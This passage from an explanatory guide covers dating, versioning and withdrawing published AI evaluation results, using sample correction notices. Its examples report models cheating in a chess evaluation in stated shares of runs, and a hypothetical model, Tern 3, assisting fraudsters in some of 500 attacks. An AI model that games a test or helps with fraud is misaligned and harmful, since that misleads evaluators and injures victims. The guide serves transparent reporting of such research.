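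The correction comes from the original source and explains where the number came from, which gives readers an explanation to replace the old story. It also leaves them free to think that 60 is too many. Its last clause is there because some readers will otherwise conclude that the chatbot is safe. The newspaper could check for this by asking a few people the same five questions about the correction. It should put the correction at the top of the article and everywhere else it posted the headline.

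### Dating, versioning and withdrawing a metric

A publisher can make later corrections easier by following a routine from the start:

1. Print the test date, the model version and the test version next to the number, and give the result its own version number.
2. Set a date to review it, such as six months later or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first.
3. When the number changes, print the old one, the new one and the reason.
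4. Tell the reporters and dashboard publishers who used the old number.
5. Mark a result "out of date" if it was right for an older model, and "withdrawn" if it was wrong. Keep the page at the same address in both cases, because old links and screenshots will still send people to look for it.
6. Test the wording again after any substantial change, as the FDA may require for a drug label.

People who quote a corrected result should name the version they used. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used figures from a 2023 analysis whose authors had found coding mistakes. The blog explained in a footnote that its figures came from the corrected article and that the major conclusions hadn't changed.

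A useful note for the chess study would have been: "Version 3, 27 August 2025. o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of runs (previously 37%). We have added o3, which cheated in 88%. We no longer treat the results for o1 and o3-mini as evidence that they would not cheat, because too many of their runs failed."

A mistake in one number can also affect others. Suppose Tern 3's evaluator discovers in July that its marking program missed 15 replies that would have helped a fraudster. The same program marked Tern 2's replies and the plain requests, so correcting only the 60 would make Tern 3 look worse by comparison than it may be. The notice should withdraw the comparisons as well:

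"We corrected this result on 8 July 2026 (version 2). Tern 3 helped in 75 of 500 attacks (15%, range 12% to 18%), not 60 as we first reported. Our marking program had missed 15 replies. We have withdrawn the comparisons with Tern 2 and with plain requests until we have marked those replies again. Tern 3 itself has not changed."
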